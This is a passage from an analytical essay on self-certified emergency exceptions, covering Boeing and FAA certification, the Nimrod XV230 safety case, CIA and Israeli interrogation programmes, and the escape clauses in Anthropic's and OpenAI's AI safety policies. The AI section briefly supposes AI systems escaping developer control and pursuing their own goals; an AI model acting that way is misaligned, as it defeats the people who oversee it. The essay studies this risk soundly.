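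The House committee found that FAA managers, who did not work for Boeing, had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) notes that FAA employees had said in a survey that they thought management was more concerned with helping the industry achieve its goals. A regulator that adopts the industry's aims can therefore favour it without being paid.

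The committee also blamed pressure to compete with Airbus, which led Boeing to cut costs and protect the production schedule. Boeing's directors were in a somewhat similar position to those in the opening example, because a rival's success made delay expensive. However, they claimed that their plane was safe, not that an emergency justified a dangerous one.

Democratic staff wrote the report, and Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. They may be right, and the committee took that compliance as proof that the regulations were inadequate. A more serious limitation is that investigators examined this case because two planes had crashed. Manufacturers have helped certify many aircraft that flew safely, so two crashes can't show how often delegation leads to a bad decision.

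### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an investigation for the British government by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel, most likely from an overflow during air-to-air refuelling, had met a hot-air duct, and that the accident was avoidable.

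The plane's safety case had been the best chance to avoid the accident. This document was meant to identify every potentially catastrophic hazard and show how to deal with it. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two parts between 2001 and 2004, and a Ministry of Defence project team finished it in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

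The Nimrod's safety case became a paperwork exercise. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a training company's repost of the report's executive summary, describes a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

The Nimrod's record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. An aircraft type with a one percent chance of such a disaster each year would still have about a 74 percent chance of getting through 30 years without one. Most of those 30 years also came before about 1989, when British Aerospace installed the permanent refuelling equipment, one of the design changes that Haddon-Cave blamed for the fire.

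BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", including the one that probably destroyed XV230. At handover meetings in 2004, it gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team didn't read them carefully either, and later classed the fatal hazard as "tolerable". In November 2004, the same kind of duct had ruptured in another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been treated as a warning.

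Haddon-Cave attributes less to self-interest than the House committee did. He calls the production of the safety case "a story of incompetence, complacency, and cynicism". He questioned BAE's ethical culture because the company concealed unfinished work, but he does not say in the summary that anyone did so for money. BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) accepted full responsibility for failings in applying its "internal processes and procedures", a description that does not mention motive.

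He connects the ministry's failures to money. Its logistics organisation was trying to cut costs by 20 percent in five years, and he found that financial targets had displaced safety as a priority. But he rejected a coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety", because he thought the problems lay in structure, culture and procedure.

Motivated reasoning may also have contributed, but we can't tell how much from this case, since someone with no stake might have been just as sure after 30 years that the plane was safe. QinetiQ's role is more instructive for anyone designing a certification system. It had not built the plane and was titled independent adviser, but nobody checked whether it had read the material.

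Haddon-Cave recommended an independent authority to oversee military airworthiness. Despite his concern about independence, he also wanted the ministry to bring safety cases in-house. He thought the project team had "outsourced its thinking", and the people who operate an aircraft have strong reasons to find out what might cause a fire.

### Hazards that nobody can measure twice

The Gujarat trial shows that changing a certifier's incentives can make the same firms report much more truthfully. It also shows that common safeguards such as compulsory rotation, professional qualifications and severe penalties are not enough on their own, since the old system already had them.

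The trial can't show which part of the reform caused its effects, because the researchers introduced most of it as a package. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. If factories could choose their auditors, lenient auditors would still attract business, and if the fee were too low, auditors would keep skipping measurements. When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at reformed factories relative to the others. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

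Random assignment and central payment could be used for almost any hazard, provided there are enough qualified certifiers who don't already work for the company. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, and more than enough of them wanted to take part. Re-checks and accuracy bonuses can't be used for a catastrophe that has never happened, because they need something to measure. A chimney that is smoking one day will probably still be smoking a week later, so a second team can check whether the first was right.

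Much of the work behind a safety judgment can still be checked. Before any crash, a second reader could have seen that BAE had left most of the Nimrod's hazards open or unclassified, and a second pilot could have repeated Boeing's simulator test. An auditor of a new technology could similarly repeat a company's tests and compare the results with those the company reported.

Regulators still could not check the final estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose a certifier puts the risk at one in 1,000 a year when it is one in 100. Ten years without a catastrophe would be 99 percent likely at her estimate and 90 percent likely at the true risk. After such a decade, a regulator would have almost no evidence that she had underestimated the risk tenfold, and would probably have paid her the accuracy bonus every year.

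## Torture programmes as a record of emergency exceptions in use

Shue predicted that torture would not stay rare once a government had an organisation able to carry it out. The United States after 2001 and Israel after 1987 both permitted brutal interrogation because they thought lives depended on it. Official inquiries later published many details of what their interrogators did. The two records support part of his prediction and complicate the rest.

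### Who certified the emergency in 2002

In late March 2002 the United States captured Abu Zubaydah, whom the CIA took to be one of al Qaeda's leaders. He became the first prisoner in the agency's secret detention programme. The CIA wanted to use ten techniques on him, including slaps, sleep deprivation, confinement in a small dark box, and waterboarding, in which an interrogator pours water over a cloth on the prisoner's face to make him feel he is drowning. The agency asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on the law, whether using these techniques would violate the federal ban on torture.

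The office replied on 1 August 2002 with two memos. The first interpreted the ban narrowly and added that an interrogator who violated it might still plead necessity, the defence that breaking the law prevented a greater harm. The Knight Institute's *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340–2340A* notes that the government later rescinded this opinion. The second memo, signed by the head of the office, Jay Bybee, approved the ten techniques for use on Abu Zubaydah.

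Bybee (2002), in *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative*, based his approval of the CIA's interrogation techniques on facts "which you have provided to us" and warned the agency that the approval might not hold if those facts changed. The CIA had told him that its interrogators were "certain" Abu Zubaydah was hiding information about planned attacks, that he was the third or fourth man in al Qaeda, and that intercepted "chatter" was as heavy as before September 11. It had also supplied the evidence that the techniques were safe, most of which came from military courses that teach American personnel to resist interrogation. Only 0.14 percent of 26,829 Air Force students had dropped out for psychological reasons, but those students knew that their instructors were on their side and that the course would end.

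The Justice Department's lawyers described what the law would allow in an emergency, but left the CIA, which wanted permission, to judge whether there was one. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) found that the department did not independently check the CIA's factual claims. Some were wrong, including those about Abu Zubaydah's rank and the interrogators' supposed certainty. The study also found that CIA lawyers had begun looking into a necessity defence in late 2001, months before the agency held anyone.

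According to Mother Jones' *OPR* (2010), the Justice Department's ethics office concluded in 2009 that Bybee and his deputy John Yoo had committed professional misconduct, but the department refused to adopt that conclusion. *Memorandum of Decision Regarding the Objections to the Findings of Professional Misconduct* (Margolis, 2010) describes the charge as a failure to provide "thorough, candid, and objective" analysis. The ethics office had also questioned whether any of the interrogations came close to the imminence and certainty of a ticking bomb. Yoo's side replied that his job was to advise on the facts the CIA presented, not to reassess them. Lawyers often work this way, but it meant that nobody outside the CIA was checking whether the emergency was real.

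It is unclear whether President George W. Bush approved the CIA's interrogation techniques before the agency used them. In a fact sheet, the CIA (2014) wrote that he authorised the programme six days after September 11. The order he signed that day allowed the agency to capture and detain dangerous people, but Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, points out that it did not provide for coercive interrogation. CIA records show no briefing of the president on the specific techniques before April 2006. By then, the agency had used them on 38 of the 39 prisoners known to have been subjected to them. Bush writes in his memoir that he approved them much earlier.

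The White House also ordered that the secretaries of state and defence receive no details of the programme until September 2003. According to a CIA email from that July, the White House was concerned that the secretary of state, Colin Powell, would "blow his stack" if he found out. Consulting several officials protects against one person's bias only if those likely to object are among them.

### Psychologists who assessed their own methods

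Two contract psychologists had drawn up the list of techniques. They came from the Air Force's resistance-training school, and according to the Senate Intelligence Committee, neither had ever been an interrogator. They used the techniques on some of the CIA's most important prisoners. They also judged whether prisoners, including some they were interrogating themselves, were mentally fit for more, and assessed whether the programme was working.

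In 2005 they formed a company, and the CIA soon outsourced nearly all of the programme to it. The company's 2006 contract could have been worth more than $180 million, and the company received $81 million before the CIA ended the contract in 2009. The CIA also agreed to cover the company's legal liability, and had paid more than $1 million under that agreement by the time of the Senate report.

In its formal response to the committee, the CIA (2013) conceded that this was a conflict of interest and that the contract had asked the psychologists to evaluate techniques they had devised. It said headquarters had ruled in early 2003 that no contractor could write a prisoner's official psychological assessment. It also defended hiring the psychologists, saying their experience was the closest then available to what it needed.

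Money explains the later part of the programme better than its beginning. The psychologists were already paid contractors in 2002, but the CIA had taken in at least 113 of its 119 known prisoners by the end of 2004, before the psychologists' company existed. They could have believed in their methods from the start simply because they had invented them. In the experiments by Moore and colleagues, agents on a fixed fee were biased too. The company's contract did give the psychologists a large financial reason not to change their minds.

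A good independent evaluation could have corrected for this. The CIA's inspector general recommended one, and the national security adviser and the committee's leaders asked for something similar. Two senior CIA officers from outside the counterterrorism centre, which ran the programme, reviewed it informally. They decided that testing the techniques would break federal rules on human experimentation, then called the programme a "success" without addressing whether the techniques worked. In 2005 the agency brought in two outsiders. One relied heavily on the centre's staff for facts, admitted lacking the necessary expertise, and reported a "great success". The other found no objective way to determine whether the techniques worked. The CIA now agrees that it never made a comprehensive, independent assessment.

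### How far the exception spread

Bybee's memo covered one man during an "increased pressure phase" of up to thirty days. The CIA went on to detain at least 119 people and used the techniques on at least 39 of them. It told the committee and the public that it had held fewer than 100.

By the committee's count, at least 26 of the 119 detainees, or 22 percent, did not meet the CIA's own standard for detention. One was an "intellectually challenged" man whom the agency held only to pressure a relative. The CIA detained two others because a prisoner invented information about them after interrogators used the techniques on him, so using the exception on one man led officials to apply it to two more. The CIA accepts that it detained some people under a flawed reading of its authority, but says others among the 26 would have qualified under the correct reading.

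Until mid-2004, interrogators also routinely used nudity and restricted diets, which the Justice Department had not approved, and they used approved techniques on at least 17 prisoners without permission from headquarters. The CIA replies that some of the techniques described as unauthorised, such as dousing with cold water, were classed as standard at the time and did not need permission for each use. That answers the charge of disobedience, but it also shows how reclassifying an exceptional measure can make it routine.

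The purpose of interrogation became much broader than finding a bomb. When a prisoner died at one site in November 2002, probably of hypothermia, headquarters declined to discipline an officer involved, partly because headquarters itself had been "motivated to extract any and all operational information" from the man. In a March 2003 memo, which the Justice Department (2009) later put online, government lawyers again suggested necessity as a possible defence, this time for military interrogations.

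However, the programme shrank over time. The CIA waterboarded three people, by its own account, and stopped in March 2003. It took in only six new prisoners after 2004 and last used any of the techniques in November 2007. The agency says its interrogators relied less on coercion from April 2003 because they had become more knowledgeable. The committee attributes the decline to press leaks, court cases, new legislation and other countries' reluctance to host the prisons. Both explanations may be partly right, but only the committee gives outsiders much credit.

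The order of events also differs from the one Shue expected, in which a trained organisation came first. The CIA had permission before it had such an organisation. It started with amateurs, and began training interrogators more than three months after it first used the techniques.

### The dispute over whether it worked

The CIA defended the programme mainly by crediting it with stopping plots and catching terrorists. The committee examined 20 of the most prominent examples and found all of them wrong in fundamental respects. In some, the success had nothing to do with what the prisoner said. In others, the agency already had the information, or the prisoner had given it before interrogators used the techniques.

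The CIA reviewed the same 20 cases and judged its claims consistently accurate in 11. It admitted isolated imprecision in four. In another four it admitted errors or imprecise wording, but thought these did not change the main point. In the last, it had said that information from prisoners "helped stop" an attack on the American consulate in Karachi, but that information had only revealed plotting and led the consulate to take further precautions.

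Both sides had an interest in the outcome. The CIA's reviewers had not made decisions in the programme, but they worked for the agency. KEYT reports that the committee's Republican members took no part in the study and that six of the seven dissented, saying they had no doubt that the programme saved lives. In a dissent quoted in MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014), they agreed with an earlier description of the study as a "prosecutor's brief". The committee's leaders had received briefings on the techniques since September 2002, so it was convenient for the committee to find that the agency had misled it. Its staff relied on documents and earlier interviews by others because a criminal investigation prevented them from questioning CIA employees.

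The CIA's concessions are therefore the firmest evidence, since they went against its interest. The agency takes no position on whether it could have obtained the same intelligence without the techniques, and says the answer will remain "unknowable". This concession matters more than the score on the 20 examples, because a plea of necessity depends on there being no milder way. The Justice Department withdrew the 2002 necessity memo in 2004, but its opinions of 2005 and 2007 still found the techniques lawful, partly because of the CIA's claim that they produced "otherwise unavailable" intelligence.

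The CIA already had some relevant experience when it began its programme. It had once told Congress that inhumane methods are counterproductive and probably lead to false answers, and it did not go back to that statement before it began. This weakens the defence one could offer, that the law requires a reasonable belief at the time and nobody in 2002 could have run the comparison.

### Israel's attempt to regulate the exception

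In Israel, a more independent body first approved the exception. In 1987 a government commission led by Moshe Landau, a former president of the Supreme Court, investigated the General Security Service, the agency that interrogates terrorism suspects. It found that interrogators had used physical pressure for about sixteen years and had routinely lied about it in court. The commission condemned the lying but concluded that the criminal law's necessity defence covered interrogators trying to prevent terrorism. It allowed "moderate physical pressure" within limits it set out in a secret annex.

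A court ordinarily considers the necessity defence after the act, on the facts of one case. The commission instead used it to approve methods in advance, and left the security service to decide which prisoners to use them on.

Israel's state comptroller later found that interrogators had regularly exceeded the commission's limits between 1988 and 1992. In 1995 the prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, said that interrogators had violently shaken some 8,000 prisoners. Shaking had recently killed a prisoner. Physical pressure was already common before 1987, so this evidence can't show that the commission's permission increased it, only that regulation had not made it rare.

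In 1999 the High Court of Justice ruled against the service. *Hypothetical Torture in the “War on Terrorism”* lists the practices the court found unlawful: shaking, two painful positions, sleep deprivation and overtightened handcuffs. The judges held that the necessity defence could not authorise such methods in advance. An interrogator who used them in a real emergency could still plead necessity if the state prosecuted him.

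On paper, Israel's arrangement resembles Shue's 1978 proposal, but Shue would have the torturer stand trial. In Israel, the attorney general could decide beforehand that a case looked like necessity and decline to prosecute. Former prisoners have filed many hundreds of complaints since 2001, and the authorities have opened almost no criminal investigations.

One of these complaints led to the Tbeish ruling of 2018. Firas Tbeish said that interrogators had beaten him and forced him into painful positions in 2012, when they suspected he knew about hidden weapons. The High Court refused to order a criminal investigation and accepted that necessity could apply to his interrogation. Under the ruling, the need to act had to be immediate, but the attack itself could be further off. A weapons store is a serious danger, but it lacks the fixed deadline of a ticking bomb, and a security service will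 usually know of several.

Still, the 1999 judgment is strong evidence that an outside check can work. A court with no stake in the interrogations banned methods that the government had defended as essential, even though the country had recently suffered a wave of suicide bombings. By most accounts, the methods became much less common afterwards.

The Israeli judges were deciding what their security service was allowed to do, and they ruled against it. American lawyers nonetheless cited the judgment in 2002 to suggest that harsh methods could fall short of torture. The Justice Department's ethics investigators, whose report later entered court records as *Decl. of Tara M. La Morte Exhibit L6* (2016), called this use of the ruling misleading.

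### Selection, secrecy and fear

These programmes are known in detail because they became scandals. A government that used torture once, in a real emergency, and then stopped would not have prompted a 6,700-page Senate study. Two cases chosen this way can't show how often emergency exceptions spread.

Argentina adds little to the count. In a passage that Scheppele quotes, General Albano Harguindeguy, a leading figure in the military dictatorship's "dirty war", defended torture by imagining a bomb about to kill 200 people in an apartment building. His government made thousands of its opponents disappear. The example shows that people can use the ticking bomb story to defend conduct that bears no resemblance to it, but it doesn't show whether the story influenced what they did.

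Secrecy can also hide cases where interrogators held back. The CIA says the Senate study left out many occasions when officers used no harsh techniques because a prisoner was cooperating, or because they expected force to stiffen his resolve. No record shows the techniques being used on 80 of the 119 known prisoners. But the agency kept few records at the site that held more than half of the 119, so the techniques may have been used on some of the 80 without being recorded.

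Interest is harder to separate from fear. Feinstein recalls how immediate the threat felt in late 2001, with anthrax arriving in the post and the public expecting more attacks. Officials with nothing to gain might also have accepted thin evidence that a prisoner knew about the next one. In a 2005 email, the deputy head of the counterterrorism centre urged a colleague to promote the programme in the press, because otherwise Congress "cuts our authorities, messes up our budget". He may have been protecting his organisation, but he would also have wanted to protect its budget if he sincerely believed the programme saved lives.

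Fear explains the first decisions better than the later ones. People afraid of an attack have a strong reason to find out whether their methods produce true information, yet the CIA went years without properly studying whether its methods did. Fear also doesn't explain why the agency destroyed its interrogation videotapes. According to additional views published with the Senate Intelligence Committee study, it did so against the explicit direction of the White House. By then, officers who had used the techniques had their reputations and possibly their liberty to protect.

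### What a narrow exception would look like

Without a standard set in advance, critics can call any repeated use of an exception "spread" and defenders can call any limit on it "narrow". The CIA waterboarded three people and then gave up the technique, so the exception stayed narrow in the number of people it reached, but not in what interrogators did to them. Bybee's memo had relied on an assurance that repetition would not be substantial, and the agency admits using waterboarding more often than it had told the Justice Department. Its own records describe one prisoner's treatment as a "series of near drownings".

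A narrow exception would have to stay close to its original terms in both respects. It would also have to keep its original purpose, so that permission to stop an attack did not become permission to collect useful intelligence. When the emergency passes, the exception should end, or at least need fresh approval from someone else. The CIA twice suspended its techniques while it waited for legal and policy approval, but it was still supplying the facts behind those decisions.

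The most useful evidence would be a record of refusals. If officers had asked to use a technique on 100 prisoners and an outside judge had allowed it for two, that would suggest the judge was distinguishing real emergencies from false ones, especially if later evidence supported the judge's decisions. If officers had used it on two prisoners and the judge had refused no requests, that might mean only that few prisoners had arrived so far. An inspector would need a complete list of prisoners, requests and decisions to tell these cases apart. The CIA never compiled a complete list even of the people it detained.

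## Emergency and competitor clauses in AI companies' safety policies

An AI company writes its own safety policy, so it can also write the exceptions, whereas the CIA had to ask another department's lawyers to approve its exception to the ban on torture. Anthropic and OpenAI have both included escape clauses in their policies, which let them loosen their own safeguards under stated conditions.

Anthropic's wording matters outside the company. Anthropic was the first developer to publish a policy of this kind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

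### An exception for extreme emergencies

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous germs. More dangerous models needed stronger safeguards, and Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not provide them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could support a pause, which would reduce its incentive to decide that a pause was unnecessary.

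Anthropic could envisage "a substantial loosening" of these rules only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped. AI also had to be useful for stopping that actor. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments, and would present its case to the public as far as it could.

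To use this exception, Anthropic would have had to make most of the judgments needed to certify that any override threshold has been crossed, although the exception did not mention ruling out milder options. Governments could have objected when consulted, but they had no veto, so Anthropic would still have made the decision.

Anthropic's policy was strict about ordinary competitors. In a footnote, Anthropic said it would measure a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI. If a rival released a model that could help terrorists, Anthropic could not treat its own model as harmless on the grounds that terrorists already had help. It wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and it wrote that other companies' catastrophic risks did not make its own acceptable. This treats the rule against endangering people as a constraint that binds the company even when others break it.

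### The competitor clause of 2024

In version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, Anthropic replaced the emergency clause with a different one, in a footnote to its rules on changing the policy. The company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protections, putting the world at serious risk. If it did so, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate. It no longer promised to consult governments before acting. Anthropic kept this wording in version 2.2, in May 2025.

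Anthropic still committed to withdrawing the model or pausing the training of comparable ones if it could not put the required safeguards in place. But it no longer promised to plan its finances for a pause, only to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" that pauses might happen.

Williams and Freund describe the new footnote as a broader version of the emergency clause. The justification also changed, from requiring in 2023 that loosening the rules help stop a catastrophe to requiring in 2024 only that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". This is a marginal risk argument, which holds that one's own contribution to a danger is small because others create it anyway. A company can make this argument without claiming that going ahead will save anybody. It therefore falls short of McMahan's lesser-evil justification, since a small addition to a large danger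 may prevent no harm.

The new clause also reversed much of the 2023 footnote on rivals. Anthropic still compared its models' ability to help weapon-makers with what people could do using the online resources of 2023, so a rival's model could not make its own seem less dangerous. But Anthropic could now justify weaker safeguards on a dangerous model by citing a rival's carelessness. If two companies had such a clause, one could lower its safeguards because it expected the other to cross a threshold without protection, and the other could then point to a real unprotected rival.

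The eleven notable changes listed in Anthropic's changelog for version 2.0 don't include the removal of the emergency clause or the addition of the competitor clause, so few readers would have noticed either.

### When a marginal risk is really small

The marginal risk argument works well for some dangers and badly for others. If a rival's unguarded model already gives complete instructions for a biological weapon to anyone who asks, a second unguarded model adds little risk, because a terrorist needs only one source.

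An AI system that escapes its developer's control is a different kind of danger. Suppose five companies each run an independent 2 percent risk of this. The chance that it happens to at least one of them is about 9.6 percent. If one company stops, the chance falls to about 7.8 percent, so each company adds about 1.8 percentage points, nearly as much as the 2 points it would add as the only developer. Its rivals would cause most of the danger, but its own share would not be negligible. Anthropic's 2024 footnote covered all its capability thresholds, including one for models that automate AI research, where part of Anthropic's concern was that models might pursue their own goals.

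OpenAI added a similar clause to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. It said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and it set four conditions. OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

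Anthropic's 2024 clause had no equivalent of the last of these conditions. That condition prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the level of the most reckless company's, but it sets a low minimum, because a developer with almost no safeguards is easy to surpass. If several companies adopted the same rule, each could reduce its protections until they were only slightly better than the worst in the industry.

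OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it had met the conditions. An outsider could easily tell whether it had made a public acknowledgement. Comparing two companies' safeguards would be harder, since both have good reasons to keep their security measures secret. The outsider could hardly check whether the overall risk of catastrophe had stayed about the same.

### The rewrite of February 2026

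In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause and divided its safeguards into two lists. One contains what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, such as maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" on its own, including security strong enough to stop well-resourced governments from stealing the most dangerous models. Anthropic withdrew promises about protections it would need later but, as Williams and Freund point out, did not lower any protection it already had in place.

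Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on what competitors do. In version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, they apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to hold its own back until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can show that the risk is contained, it promises to delay until it matches their precautions.

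The 2026 policy reverses the burden of proof. The 2024 clause kept Anthropic bound by its safeguards unless it found a careless rival, while the 2026 policy frees it from the stricter requirements unless it finds that it has no close rivals or that all of them are careful. Suppose there are five competitors, and Anthropic is 80 percent sure that each one is careful. If its doubts about them are independent, it should be only 33 percent sure that all five are, which falls short of strong evidence. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold, and in those cases the 2026 policy generally leaves it free of the stricter requirements, though the 2024 clause would have kept it bound by its safeguards.

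The company clarified in April 2026 that it can still pause voluntarily, and it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations its commitments don't cover. Outsiders can't rely on this as they could on a commitment, because the company would be deciding whether to stop when it had the most to lose by stopping.

Anthropic also redefined its key terms. In 2023 it defined a catastrophe as an AI model directly killing thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 2026 versions refer to "the most severe potential harms", such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems. The newer definition is vaguer and seems to set a much higher bar, although the thresholds for particular weapons still describe the harms they concern.

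Anthropic also raised its threshold for automated AI research. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy updates page that its latest model could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Crossing that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain in writing how it had addressed the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals. It admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming difficult and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced this threshold with one for models that could compress two years of AI progress into a single year.

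In July, Anthropic specified that AI tools would not cross the newer threshold merely by dramatically speeding up progress if other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace the same. It reasoned that the threshold should detect the start of runaway improvement, and that a steady pace is not a sign of this. The reasoning is plausible, but the specification also makes the threshold harder to cross, which benefits the company that wrote it.

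### Who decides now

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it estimates the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify them. Its own specialists write the draft, and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development may continue. After deciding, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees parts of the policy.

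Arguments about rivals get more scrutiny. If Anthropic finds that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it adds little to that risk, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and push for regulation. If the marginal risk argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

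This improves on the 2024 footnote because it gives two more bodies a say over an argument that a self-interested company would find convenient. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about how to interpret the policy, so the same officer who approves the report may also decide whether the argument played a major role, and therefore whether others need to approve the report too. The board and the trust see every report and could object, but only after the decision was made.

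Outside review is compulsory only when both a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public report that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand a review at any time, and the choice of reviewers requires its approval. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic also rules out teams whose income and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them.

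The factories in Gujarat chose their own auditors under much weaker rules, and competition rewarded lenient auditors. Anthropic's reviewers can criticise a decision but can't block it, which is their main limitation. The company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving a report, but it may already have acted by then. It also shares the complete report with at least 200 employees, who can report violations anonymously. These employees know more than most outsiders, but their jobs depend on the company.

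In the July 2026 version of its safety policy, Anthropic still writes that the race it fears "has not yet arisen". This denial is weaker evidence than it would have been in 2024, when it went against the company's interest, because Anthropic no longer has to declare anything before it goes ahead.

### The case for the change

Anthropic's main defence is that one careful company can't make the world safe alone. It argues that if it paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Suppose Anthropic's models add two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, but pausing would lead its rivals to add three more. Pausing would then raise the total risk by one point. If the rivals added only one more, pausing would lower the total risk by one point. Anthropic estimates neither number in the policy, so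 a reader who accepts the argument may still not know whether it favours going ahead.

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons, based on two and a half years of experience. It had expected that crossing a capability threshold would produce clear evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead it found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. More powerful models appeared before longer laboratory studies were finished. Meanwhile, American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth.

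Some of the promised protections might also have been impossible for one company to provide. The research organisation RAND had concluded that the security needed against the most capable government hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise in name by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it rejected this as against the spirit of the policy.

The strongest argument is that the promise to pause made Anthropic a worse judge of whether it needed to pause. Under the older policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to buy very expensive protections or stop work, so it had a motive not to declare it, as Williams and Freund explain. Removing the automatic penalty gave Anthropic less reason to avoid admitting that a model was dangerous.

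Williams and Freund consider three things that Anthropic could have done. It could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the competitor clause to escape it, which would have tempted the company to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could have dropped the commitment openly and promised more information, as it did. They think this was the best option, because a company should be honest about its constraints instead of leaving promises in place that it won't keep.

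Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, also objects to binding commitments in general. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky thinks companies know too little about the future to choose such commitments wisely, and will regret some of them. He says he has written down circumstances in which pausing would be a good idea. But a pause at the wrong time could fail to alarm anyone and simply send customers and researchers to a less careful rival.

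Uncertainty about the future is a good reason to avoid detailed rules about particular safeguards, but a weaker reason to avoid a general commitment to stop when the danger is unacceptable. People usually make such commitments because they don't trust their own future judgment under pressure.

The argument about incentives is convincing about the problem, but there are other solutions. A company that can't judge honestly when the answer might force it to stop could let somebody else judge and keep the obligation to stop. Anthropic comes close to accepting this. It writes that the best arrangement would probably be for outside bodies to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. It adds that no well-established organisations yet do this kind of review.

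Removing the penalty also reduces what an honest answer can achieve. In Gujarat, more truthful audits cut pollution mainly at the factories the regulator was likely to punish. If Anthropic reports that its models are dangerous and continues anyway, the public will be better informed, but will be safer only if a government, a customer or another company responds. Anthropic itself complains that governments have been slow to respond.

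### What the critics object to

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complains that people relied on Anthropic's earlier promise to pause, and that having a good reason to break a promise does not remove the obligation to answer for breaking it. He does not think Anthropic should have paused merely because it had once said it would. He also credits it for announcing the change before it needed to break the rule, which he considers more honest than rewriting the policy just before a release.

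He quotes a critic who said that the original policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and suggested the critic had not read the policy. Another critic, Oliver Habryka, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast. Hubinger maintains that he was describing the conditions as they stood, not promising that they would never change. His reading is defensible, since the original policy let the board amend it, but a listener could easily have heard a promise.

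Habryka argues that Anthropic's employees gained social approval for working at a company that was helping to drive the AI race, because they could point to its commitment to stop. Anthropic had this benefit from 2023 onward, but it would have had to give something up only if it had to pause. An interested party that can withdraw a promise before having to keep it has a reason to promise too much, even if everyone involved is sincere at the time.

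Mowshowitz also thinks the new policy gives Anthropic an excuse for almost anything, because the company can nearly always point to someone less careful and carry on, however great the risk. Unlike in 2024, it doesn't have to wait for a rival to cross a dangerous threshold before crossing one itself. He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever takes a long pause at significant cost to itself.

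Williams and Freund share some of these worries despite their favourable verdict. A costly pause would have been a credible warning to governments. A company will not have the same effect by reporting that the risk is unacceptable while defending a release. Other companies might also cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises without publishing anything more in return. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, so losing the commitment troubled them less than it troubled people who had believed in it.

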